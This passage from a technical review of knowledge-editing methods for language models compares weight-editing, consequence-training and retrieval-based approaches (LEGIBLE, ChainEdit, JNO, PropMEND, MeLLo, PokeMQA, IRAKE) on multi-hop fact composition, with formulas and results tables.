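Editing deeper layers has limited benefit because the edits carry over less well to rephrased prompts. The researchers compared the subject's keys in original and rephrased prompts and found that their cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to about 0.50 in layer 25. When they edited the second fact of a chain and asked about it directly in new words, GPT-J answered 79.7% correctly after an edit in layer 5 and 28.1% after one in layer 20. Moving this edit from layer 5 to layer 20 still raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 3.9% to 10.0%. When the edited fact was the first hop, the same move reduced two-hop accuracy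 from 28.3% to 3.3%, so no single layer suits both positions.

*Redundant Editing* runs ROME separately on several layers of the original model and then loads all the changed layers together. Editing six layers between 5 and 20 raised accuracy from 3.9% to 39.8% when the edited fact was the second hop, but lowered it from 28.3% to 23.3% when the edited fact was the first hop.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because a model can get these second-hop questions right by repeating the object that ROME has just written, as with the copyable answers in RippleEdits. Redundant Editing seems to make the model repeat that object too readily. The model's accuracy on the other, unedited fact in these chains fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. On a separate test, its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became much more repetitive.

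Even a single edit has some of this effect. After first-hop edits in layer 5, the model answered 85 two-hop questions correctly. When the researchers removed the new bridge entity from the possible answers, that number rose to 121, close to the 125 that the unedited model reached with the same correction. In many of the failures, the model ranked the right answer just below the bridge entity. We can't attribute these failures to a stored conclusion, because the model gave the new bridge entity instead of the old answer.

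### Facts that fine-tuning stores but the model can't use

Fine-tuning can change every layer, so it is less likely to fail because it missed one. But fine-tuned models also struggle to use new facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six Qwen and Llama models biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to them. The models recalled at least 97% of these facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them.

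Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state at the first entity's name from one layer to another within the same question, much as in back-patching. With the most effective layers, accuracy on the biomedical chains rose from 8–18% to 32–54%. As a control, they inserted states from unrelated facts into three Qwen models, which reached only 15–19%, compared with 44–54% with states from the same question. The models therefore held information that they weren't using at the layers where it was needed. The gains are an upper limit, however, because they come from the layers that worked best.

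Their training method, *layer-wise representation self-distillation* (LRSD), tries to move this information during fine-tuning. It adds a term that pulls the state at the subject's name halfway up the model towards the state three-quarters of the way up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LRSD}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - \text{sg}(h_i^{\text{late}})\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}.$$

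Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the name, and sg means that training treats the later state as fixed and changes only the earlier one. LRSD nearly doubled chaining accuracy in two small Qwen models and raised it by a relative 20% or so in two small Llama models. The Qwen models started low, so doubling their accuracy would still leave most chains unanswered.

LRSD assumes that the later state is a good target for the earlier one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, by Zhiyun Shi of Nanyang Technological University, disputes this. Shi argues that fine-tuning prepares the model to output "Elvis Presley" after "The performer of Imagine is", which differs from making the phrase "the performer of Imagine" represent Elvis as an entity that later layers can retrieve facts about.

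### Questions whose answer the edit never wrote

Most two-hop questions in MQuAKE's usual test set can't reveal this problem. In 241 of the 300 test cases for Qwen2.5, the answer is the object that the edit wrote, and plain fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% of such questions right across three models. Shi therefore selected 213 questions in which the edit changes the first hop and the answer is an unedited fact about the new bridge entity. For example, after an edit changes the band The Fireballs' country of origin to England, the model must name the head of state of the country where the band originated.

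After fine-tuning, all three models answered 30% of these questions correctly. CaKE, which adds practice questions written for each edit, scored about the same, at 27% to 34%. Depending on the model and method, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the bridge entity that the edit had written. For example, when asked for the head of state in the Fireballs question, the fine-tuned model answered "England".

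To see what the bridge phrase represented, Shi compared its hidden state with the unedited model's states for the new and old entities in plain sentences such as "This is about England". At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one for 23% of questions before the edit and for fewer than 40% after fine-tuning or CaKE. The 23% shows that the measure is noisy, since nothing should favour the new entity before the edit, but the edits still changed surprisingly little at that position.

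Shi tested whether this mattered by taking the fine-tuned models and replacing the state at the end of the bridge phrase with the unedited model's state for the new entity, without changing the weights. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the 213 questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% on Qwen2.5, 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3, depending on how Shi had trained the edit. Accuracy was at most 20% when Shi inserted the state for the old entity or an unrelated one. The later layers could therefore retrieve many of the answers once they received the right entity in a form they could use.

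### LEGIBLE

Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, trains the bridge phrase to produce this kind of state without a patch. If the edit makes Elvis Presley the performer of "Imagine", the subject $s$ is the song and the new object $o$ is Elvis. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, the ordinary loss on the new fact and six paraphrases, teaches the model to state the fact. The second term is

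$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2},$$

where $d(s)$ is a description such as "the performer of Imagine" or "Imagine's performer", and $h_t(d(s))$ is the hidden state at its last token after layer $t$. The target $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's state after the same layer when it reads the name in "This is about Elvis Presley". The term is zero when the description and the name produce the same state. The model being edited supplies the wording of the descriptions, and training includes no composed questions.

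The third term protects other subjects $s'$ of the same relation, such as songs by other performers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s' \in S'} \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s')) - h_t^{0}(d(s')) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_t^{0}(d(s')) \rVert^2},$$

where $h_t^0$ is the state in the unedited model and $S'$ contains three such subjects. Without this term, the model forgets more facts about the other subjects. The weight $w$ is 3.

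To choose $t$, Shi blocked attention to the bridge phrase from each layer upward in turn and picked the shallowest starting layer at which the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers, since attention to the phrase has little effect from there on. The chosen layers were 24 for Qwen2.5, 18 for Llama 3 and 26 for Qwen3. Aligning Qwen2.5 at layer 10 worked less well because the state drifted away from the target again in later layers.

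The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. The first row gives the unedited models' accuracy on the same chains with their original facts.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

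LEGIBLE's models answered these questions with the edited fact more often than the unedited models answered them with their own facts. About three-quarters of the test questions contained none of the training descriptions word for word, and accuracy on these was 62% to 69%, so the advantage doesn't depend on repeating those descriptions. When the edited fact was the second hop, LEGIBLE's accuracy was 73% to 94%, compared with at most 12% for AlphaEdit.

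The choice of target seems to matter most. When Shi kept everything else the same but pulled the bridge phrase towards the model's input or output vector for the new entity's name, accuracy was only 22% to 27%. Balesni and colleagues had tried similar targets without getting models to represent the bridge entity. On their questions about invented people and real things, LEGIBLE reached 49% accuracy in Llama 3 and 41% in Qwen2.5, about three to four times that of plain fine-tuning.

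AlphaEdit's scores fit this explanation too. It writes to early layers at the subject's name and never trains the bridge phrase, but its edits still moved the phrase's state towards the new entity more than fine-tuning did. LRSD did worse than plain fine-tuning here, and Llama 3 retained only 7% of the unrelated facts it had before editing. Dai and colleagues developed LRSD to teach smaller models unfamiliar facts, so this isn't a direct test of their results.

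LEGIBLE also has a side effect on facts about other subjects with the same relation. It preserved 46% to 66% of these facts, compared with 93% to 99% for AlphaEdit and 26% to 42% for fine-tuning.

Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 already knew, without changing their content. The test questions asked for new second hops and described the bridge entity in words that training hadn't used. LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced it to 57%. The way a model stores a fact, even one from pretraining, may therefore make the fact easier to state than to use.

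### What a repaired bridge rules out

Suppose a model names Elvis as the performer of "Imagine" after an edit but still gives Yoko Ono as the performer's spouse. Suppose also that the model answers "Priscilla Presley" when we insert the hidden state for Elvis at the end of "the performer of Imagine". Its later layers can evidently find Elvis's spouse, and any direct link from the song to Ono is too weak to override that answer. The edit failed because it didn't change what the phrase represents. An editor would need to repair the premise but wouldn't need to find and change a separate conclusion.

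Shi's patching test supports this reading for the questions it repaired, roughly 30% on Qwen2.5, but it doesn't rule out that the models had stored conclusions. Replacing the whole state at "Imagine" also removes information about the song that a direct route could use. This matters less for phrases like "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", because the patch falls on the last word and the model still has access to the skater's name. A repaired bridge could also override a stored answer that remains in the weights.

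LEGIBLE still failed on 29% to 38% of the 213 questions. Unedited models missed 32% to 43% of the fill-in-the-blank versions even when Shi inserted the right entity into them. The models got only 86% to 91% of the second facts right, which explains some of these errors, and a stored conclusion could explain others. The usual scoring is lenient, since it accepts the right answer anywhere in the output to either of two forms of the question. Under a stricter score, which rejects outputs that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE scores 45% to 53% and fine-tuning 11% to 21%.

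The main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, LEGIBLE scored 78% and fine-tuning 38%. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* is a preprint by a single author who also ran the competing methods. No other group seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

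## Editing methods that train on the consequences

LEGIBLE trains a model on the new fact alone and relies on the model to infer the consequences. Other methods derive some of the consequences first and train the model on those too. This can produce correct answers even if the model never combines facts itself, but the list of consequences is long.

### How fast the list grows

Suppose an edit makes Elvis Presley the performer of "Imagine". A one-step consequence follows from this edit and one other fact, and a two-step consequence follows from the edit and two other facts.

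| Steps | Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | Yoko Ono | Priscilla Presley |
| One | Where was the performer of "Imagine" born? | Liverpool | Tupelo |
| One | Who performed the title track of the album *Imagine*? | John Lennon | Elvis Presley |
| Two | Where was the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" born? | Tokyo | Brooklyn |
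| Two | In which country was the performer of "Imagine" born? | United Kingdom | United States |
| Two | Who is the spouse of the performer of the title track of *Imagine*? | Yoko Ono | Priscilla Presley |

To count them, suppose that every entity is the subject of $b$ facts and the object of $b$ others. In a chain with $n$ other facts, the edited fact can take any of $n + 1$ positions, and there are $b$ choices for each of the others. That makes

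$$(n+1)\,b^n$$

consequences. In the random graph that Wang and colleagues used, $b$ is about 20, so one edit has about 40 one-step consequences, 1,200 two-step ones and 32,000 three-step ones. Nobody would ask most of these questions, but a method that trains on consequences still has to choose which ones to cover.

A harder problem is that a model trained on "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is Priscilla Presley" may store that statement as another fact. If a later edit restored Lennon as the performer, the model would still answer "Priscilla Presley". The editing method would have created the direct storage that makes derived facts hard to update. Success on the trained consequences can't rule this out, so tests on consequences the method did not train on are more informative.

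### Letting the model write the list

In Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, the model produces its own list. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is everything that follows from them, and the method tries to bring a model closer to holding all of it:

1. Give the model a statement and prompt it to write other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
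2. Optionally, ask the model to check each of these relationships, and discard the doubtful ones.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, and find the most probable set of truth values that is logically consistent.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements that come out true.

If $r_j$ is a statement and $t_j$ its truth value, the third step looks for

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T) \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j),$$

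where $c(T)$ is 1 if the truth values fit together and 0 if they don't. Suppose the model gives the original statement a 60% chance of being true, and gives 20% to a statement that follows from it. Judged separately, the first would count as true and the second as false, which is inconsistent. Making both true has a score of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and making both false has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the method rejects the original statement.

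This step matters most when nobody has checked the original statements. Akyürek and colleagues tried the method on statements the model had generated, then showed the model pairs of similar claims, only one of them true, such as that Zendaya grew up in the United States or that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell from 34% to 19%. When making an edit, they fix the new fact as true, and the third step only discards statements that conflict with it.

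One method edited Llama 2 7B by training it on question-answer pairs made from the consequences of each edit. In one version, the model first recalled facts related to the edit and then combined them with the edited fact. The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
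| Direct implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Implications with recalled facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds of implication | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The 41.7% is uncertain because ten edits give only 30 questions per run, but the decline with more edits is clear. Some of the failures probably occur because the model derives consequences from its existing knowledge. If another edit changes a fact it used, the consequence is already wrong when training begins. The method also generates only one layer of implications, while MQuAKE's chains contain up to four facts.

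The method also helped with the reversal curse. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child from the parent 2% of the time, compared with 48% after deductive closure training. On two sets of facts linking people with descriptions, accuracy in the reverse direction rose only from 3–4% to 11–16%. The model can write the reversed statement in the first step and then train on it, so even the large gain may come from storing it as a second fact. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a prompt tailored to this test could easily generate all of its answers.

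### Deriving the list from rules

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, use explicit rules to decide what follows from an edit. To find these rules, they searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often connect the same two entities as a single relation does. For example, the country of a person's birthplace is often their country of nationality. The search gave 3,120 candidate rules. They then had the language model rate how generally each rule holds, and kept those rated true or usually true, with some further selection by hand.

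In one worked example, an edit changes Alice's father to Carol. Under one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of their father, so the method prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is". The model outputs "Mary", and the method adds to the edit the fact that Alice's mother is Mary. An existing editor such as MEMIT then writes both facts into the model together.

When an edit makes two people siblings, the rule that siblings share a father doesn't determine whose father should change. Dong and colleagues write the two possibilities as separate templates and leave the choice to the user.

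The method was tested on the popular subset of RippleEdits. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with MEMIT and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table combines the two compositionality criteria.

| Method | Edit success | Logical generalization | Compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 18.6% | 34.3% |
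| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0% | 58.7% | 37.4% |
| LoRA | 100.0% | 23.7% | 41.7% |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9% | 65.7% | 51.0% |

MEMIT's lower edit success comes from its trouble with several edits to one subject, and a modified version brought it back to 98.2%.

Logical generalization covers facts such as who someone's mother is after an edit to their father, and Dong and colleagues mined rules for the same relations that RippleEdits uses. The large gain therefore mostly shows that the model learned the facts generated for its training. Compositionality questions more often ask for a fact further along the chain, and the gain on them was 3 points with MEMIT and 9 with LoRA.

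Writing the consequence separately may still be the right remedy for these facts. A model has probably read who someone's mother is and stored that directly, in which case editing the father would not change it. Another of their tests fits this explanation. Putting the other necessary fact in the prompt, without ChainEdit, raised compositionality from 33% to 68% but logical generalization only from 19% to 33%. The added fact often contains the answer, so some of the improvement probably comes from copying. But the model could copy equally well in both cases, and something else kept most of the logical generalization answers wrong.

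### Planning the changes together

A longer list of consequences means more changes to the same weights, and these changes can interfere with each other and with facts that should stay the same. *Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (JNO), which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026, plans all the changes before making any of them. It uses logical rules to list facts that should change with the edit, and it also lists related facts that should not.

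Like ROME and MEMIT, JNO treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for a key. For the edit and each fact that should change with it, $k_i$ is the key and $o_i^*$ the new object. JNO looks for the values $v_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2.$$

The first term makes each value produce the right object. The second keeps each value close to what the layer returns now, and $d_i$ makes this penalty larger if the key resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same. The third term pulls two values together when their keys are close, since the weight $s_{ij}$ is then large. This term is needed because a matrix can't return very different values for nearly identical keys without a large change. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

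JNO then checks whether the planned values would produce the right objects. It cancels the edit if the main fact or more than one consequence fails this check. Otherwise it writes the values with AlphaEdit's procedure.

Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same lists of facts. With Llama 3 8B on the popular part of RippleEdits, the scores were:

| Method | Edit success | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Relation specificity | Preservation |
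|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| GLAME | 98.7% | 63.1% | 48.6% | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

MEMIT scored 58.3% on logical generalization, almost the same as the 58.7% it reached with ChainEdit and far above the 18.6% it reached when it wrote only the edit. The set-ups differ, but most of the improvement seems to come from having the list. Joint planning improves results further and helps most with facts that should stay the same. Removing the second term lowered relation specificity by 16 points and preservation by 19. Removing the third lowered logical generalization and compositionality by about 11 points.

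The check rejected 3.7% of the requested edits, which partly explains the lower edit success. Without the check, JNO made 98.9% of the edits successfully and still scored 66.4% on logical generalization. These results don't separate consequences JNO had written from ones the model inferred, so they can't show whether better planning also improves composition.

### Practice questions

Some methods train the model on questions about a sample of the new fact's consequences, so that it might learn to use the fact in other questions. The small-model experiments offer some support for this, since the model could use a fact as a second hop once the training questions had used it that way.

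CaKE uses a separate language model to write practice questions for each edit, designed to exercise the circuits that the edited model uses for multi-hop reasoning. When Shi reran CaKE on three models, they answered 73% to 75% of MQuAKE's two-hop questions correctly, compared with 67% to 71% after plain fine-tuning. But according to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, the gain came entirely from questions whose answers were already in CaKE's training text. On the 213 questions that ask for an unedited fact about the new bridge entity, CaKE did about as well as fine-tuning.

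BRACE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2026, is designed to make the two facts easier to connect. Its training sentences describe the bridge entity in similar ways wherever it appears, for instance as "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". They also include known facts about the entity, with descriptions from the same pool. In Shi's tests, BRACE scored 36% to 37% on the 213 questions, compared with 30% for fine-tuning. This required longer outputs, because a model trained with BRACE tends to write a description before each name. Under the ten-token limit used for the other methods, BRACE scored only 24% to 26%.

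Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, combine practice questions with *self-distillation*, in which one copy of a model teaches another. One of their examples makes a fictional Robert Sterling the chief executive of McDonald's:

1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story about the appointment.
2. The model being edited recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that also need the new fact. One is "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
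3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

For a question $q$, a story $c$ and a response $r$, the student's training minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big),$$

which measures how far its predictions are from the teacher's. The teacher's weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and training changes the student's weights $\theta'$.

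The results below are for Qwen3-32B. The last two columns cover only the questions from FictBio that need two or three new facts. FictBio is a dataset of realistic updates that mostly involve fictional people.

| Training | MQuAKE, immediate | MQuAKE, chain of thought | Several new facts, immediate | Several new facts, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 23.7% | 27.1% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
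| Distillation on direct questions | 36.0% | 41.8% | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| Distillation on multi-hop questions | 89.0% | 43.6% | 71.9% | 99.0% |
| The same, with the teacher's written reasoning | – | 83.0% | – | 58.3% |

Replacing direct practice questions with multi-hop ones raised immediate accuracy on MQuAKE from 36% to 89%. Some of this gain may come from practice questions that happened to cover the same consequences as the test. Gao and colleagues also tested questions in unfamiliar forms, but these could still cover consequences the model had practiced. Questions that need several new facts are a better test, because each practice question combines one new fact with facts the model already knew. On these questions, multi-hop practice raised immediate accuracy by only 9 points.

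The fall from 89.0% to 43.6% when the same model wrote out its reasoning may be a sign of direct storage, since a model that has stored only the conclusion gains nothing from writing out the premises. Much of the fall could also come from worse recall of the edited facts themselves, which dropped from 98.6% to 72.3%. Gao and colleagues blame the implausible edits in MQuAKE. After one edit, the model wrote that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called this fictional, and returned to what it had learned before the edit. Training on the teacher's written reasoning largely prevented this, but it made results worse on the realistic updates, where the student sometimes repeated steps that didn't fit the question.

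In Shi's version of self-distillation, the models answered 34% to 38% of the 213 questions correctly, a little better than with fine-tuning but well below their score on their original facts. These results may understate how well the method works, because Shi used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave the teacher the bare fact instead of a story. Gao and colleagues found that bare facts worked much worse. Some teachers generated reasoning about having to accept the user's claim even though it conflicted with reality, and students trained on such reasoning treated the new fact as a temporary assumption.

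### Training a second network to make the edit

For PropMEND, Liu and colleagues train a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces changes to another network's weights, on thousands of example edits with known consequences. For each new fact, the hypernetwork transforms the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use into a different weight change. Making this edit doesn't require a list of the new fact's consequences.

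The training has two nested loops. The inner loop makes one edit. It calculates the loss on the text of the new fact $f$, passes the gradient through the hypernetwork $g_\phi$, and applies the result to the model's weights $W$:

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\log p_W(f), \qquad \tilde{W} = W + g_\phi(\nabla_W L_{\text{in}}).$$

The outer loop then asks the edited model $P$ questions about the consequences and calculates

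$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_W \,\|\, p_{\tilde{W}}\big).$$

The first term is low when the edited model gives the right answers $a_i$ to the questions $q_i$. The second is low when the edit leaves the model's predictions on an unrelated question unchanged. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The outer loop adjusts only the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$, and the next example starts from the original model. After training, each edit needs only the inner loop.

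MEND, which PropMEND extends, uses paraphrases of the edited fact in the outer loop. Switching back to paraphrases lowered one PropMEND version's score on questions about consequences from 57% to 11%, so most of the gain comes from training on the consequences.

On RippleEdits questions whose answers don't appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT. To avoid the obscure facts in RippleEdits, Liu and colleagues built a second dataset around well-known entities. In one edit, a fictional Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then name the currency of the country where he was born. The researchers excluded some real entities, such as countries, and some relations, such as currency, from the hypernetwork's training. The table shows accuracy for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion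 parameters.

| Method | Entity and relation seen | New entity | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND, 4,000 training edits | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger hypernetwork and 30,000 edits | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |

Even in the first column, the edits are new, so no one had trained the model on the consequences of Jacobson's birthplace. But the hypernetwork could have learned which answers go with the United States and written "dollar" directly into the model's weights as a fact about Jacobson. With only 189 real entities and 38 relations, it could learn many such pairs. That would explain why more training made it almost perfect on familiar pairs but didn't help when both parts were new. The remaining lead over the other methods, which score at most 11.2% in the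 last column, suggests that it also learned something more general about making facts usable. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits. Their main hypernetwork has 163 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the model it edits, but the larger one has 3.4 billion, more than twice as many.

### What happens at the next edit

Training a model on the consequences of a fact can both store those consequences in the model and teach it to derive them. Feng and colleagues found both effects when they transferred the weight changes from such training to a model with different facts. The methods above probably also produce a mixture of the two, and that mixture determines what happens when a premise changes again.

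A direct test would edit the performer of "Imagine" to Elvis Presley, train on the consequences, then change only the performer back to Lennon and ask for the performer's spouse. The answer "Priscilla Presley" would mean that the first edit had left a stored conclusion. None of the experiments above does this. In the main ChainEdit tests, Dong and colleagues undo each edit before making the next. Gao and colleagues made edits in five successive batches, and performance on earlier edits declined only modestly, but they list conflicting edits as an unsolved problem.

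Rules can partly solve this by deriving the consequences again. If Alice's father changes a second time, ChainEdit can look up the new father's spouse and replace Alice's mother. If Carol remarries, the update is harder because the method has to find everyone whose father is Carol. The earlier edit taught the model to get from Alice to Carol, but because of the reversal curse, it probably can't get from Carol to Alice. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as rules are added. An editor could avoid the reverse lookup by recording, outside the model, every consequence it has written and the premises behind it.

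## Methods that supply the new fact when the question is asked

An editor can also leave the model's weights unchanged and write only the changed premises in a list outside the model, called an *edit store*. The model then works out the consequences each time someone asks a question. It splits the question into single hops, a program looks up each hop in the store, and a matching edit overrides the model's own answer. If the store contains "The performer of Imagine is Elvis Presley", that should be the only edit needed for questions about the performer's spouse, birthplace and father, and for longer chains through any of them.

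### MeLLo, hop by hop

Zhong and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, MeLLo, along with their MQuAKE test. A prompt with a few worked examples shows the model how to proceed. One example asks for the capital of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse, after an edit that makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada:

1. The model asks itself who Ivanka Trump's spouse is and answers "Jared Kushner". The program retrieves the stored edit closest to this subquestion. It doesn't contradict the answer, so the model keeps it.
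2. The model asks for Kushner's country of citizenship and answers "United States". The program retrieves the edit about Kushner, which does contradict this answer, so the model continues with Canada.
3. The model asks for the capital of Canada and answers "Ottawa". No stored edit contradicts this, and it becomes the final answer.

The edit doesn't cover capitals, so the model takes the last fact from its weights. The model may also have stored "Washington" as a direct answer to the whole question, but this does no harm because the model answers in steps. It writes out each intermediate answer, so it doesn't need latent composition either. This avoids most of the obstacles to editing the weights, such as second copies in the upper layers and bridge entities in an unusable form.

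MeLLo did better than weight editing when *PokeMQA* compared them on MQuAKE's 3,000 chains with Llama 2 7B. Given the edits for one chain at a time, MeLLo answered 33.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.2% for fine-tuning and 15.0% for MEMIT. MeLLo still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, even though the new facts were available in plain text.

### Right answers from skipped steps

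MeLLo uses a single prompt to have the model split the question, answer each part, and judge whether a stored edit contradicts the answer. *PokeMQA* shows how this can go wrong with a question about the head of state of the country that the band Buckcherry comes from. GPT-3.5 asked for the band's country of origin and answered "United States". The program retrieved the statement that the US head of state is Joe Biden. The model correctly noted that this didn't contradict its answer, but then took "Joe Biden" as the answer to the subquestion and stopped.

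Here the mistake produced the right final answer, and this seems to have happened often. On the part of MQuAKE based on real changes, MeLLo with Llama 2 answered 97.7% of questions correctly when the store held only the edit for the question being asked, but it got every intermediate step right on only 0.21% of them. With a single edit in the store, every lookup returns that edit, and a model that copies the edit's object as its answer will often be right. When the store held all 96 edits from this part of MQuAKE, accuracy fell to 62.6%.

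PokeMQA, the method, takes the conflict check away from the language model and gives it to a *scope detector*, made of two small classifiers trained for the purpose. The first classifier, $g_1$, quickly compares a subquestion $q$ with each stored edit $t$ and discards most of them. The second, $g_2$, reads the subquestion together with each remaining edit. If several edits pass the first check, the detector returns

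$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; g_2(t, q) \quad \text{such that} \quad g_1(t,q) \geq 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ g_2(t,q) \geq 0.5.$$

If only one edit passes the first check, the detector returns it without running the second. The language model then answers the subquestion from the returned edit, or from its own knowledge if no edit passes. PokeMQA also adds a short Wikidata description of the question's main entity, such as "Messi, a human", to help the model find the first subquestion.

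The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on the 3,000 chains, first with only one chain's edits in the store and then with all 2,786 edits.

| Method | One chain's edits: right answer | One chain's edits: every step right | All edits: right answer | All edits: every step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 57.4% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| PokeMQA | 67.3% | 56.4% | 45.9% | 39.8% |

About half of MeLLo's right answers in the first column came with a wrong or missing step, compared with about a sixth of PokeMQA's. The scores with all edits understate both methods. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, found that edits from other cases conflict with the expected answer in 998 of these 3,000 cases, so a method that applied every edit perfectly would be marked wrong on about a third of them. Zhong, Lu and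 colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, argue that the field can advance only with more reliable tests than this one.

### When the question hides the edited fact

A lookup can succeed only if the edited fact answers one of the subquestions. Liu and colleagues use the term *edit skipping* for cases where the model's reasoning misses an edit that should have changed its answer. In one of their examples, the edit changes who the president of the United States is, and the question is where the current First Lady was born. If the model's first subquestion is "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", it doesn't match the edit about the president, and the model may answer from its weights with the old president's wife.

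This is another case of direct storage, within a single subquestion. "First Lady" is short for a composed fact, the spouse of the president, but it looks like a single hop, and texts about First Ladies state the answer directly. Splitting a question avoids a stored conclusion only if one of the subquestions is about the edited premise. The same problem should affect consequences that follow from a rule. If an edit changes Alice's father, "Who is Alice's mother?" contains nothing to split, and nothing in a store that holds only the new father indicates that the answer should change.

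Splitting a question too finely also causes edit skipping. In another case, the store held the false edit that Los Angeles is in Asia. PokeMQA generated a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in, which didn't match the edit, and then produced a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues' method, IRAKE, searches the store before splitting the question:

1. Retrieve the three stored edits most similar to the full question, and have the model choose the one most useful for the first split, or none.
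2. Show the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Who is the president of the USA?", as a guide for writing its subquestion.
3. Look up the resulting subquestion in the store with PokeMQA's detector, and answer it.
4. Rewrite the original question to include that answer, and repeat.

IRAKE also shows the model how a similar question was solved, if its library of 500 worked cases contains one. Because a worked case can mislead the model, IRAKE records each point where it uses one. If it finds no edit in the steps that follow, it returns to that point and tries again without the worked case.

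The table gives accuracy with Llama 3 8B. The mixed set has 2,002 cases with two to four hops and no conflicting edits. The other set has 429 four-hop cases in which all four facts have changed.

| Method | Mixed lengths, one case's edits | Mixed lengths, all edits | Four hops, one case's edits | Four hops, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with chain of thought | 18.0% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
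| MeLLo | 36.6% | 14.3% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| PokeMQA | 48.2% | 36.8% | 34.0% | 27.2% |
| IRAKE | 65.3% | 55.2% | 52.5% | 40.8% |

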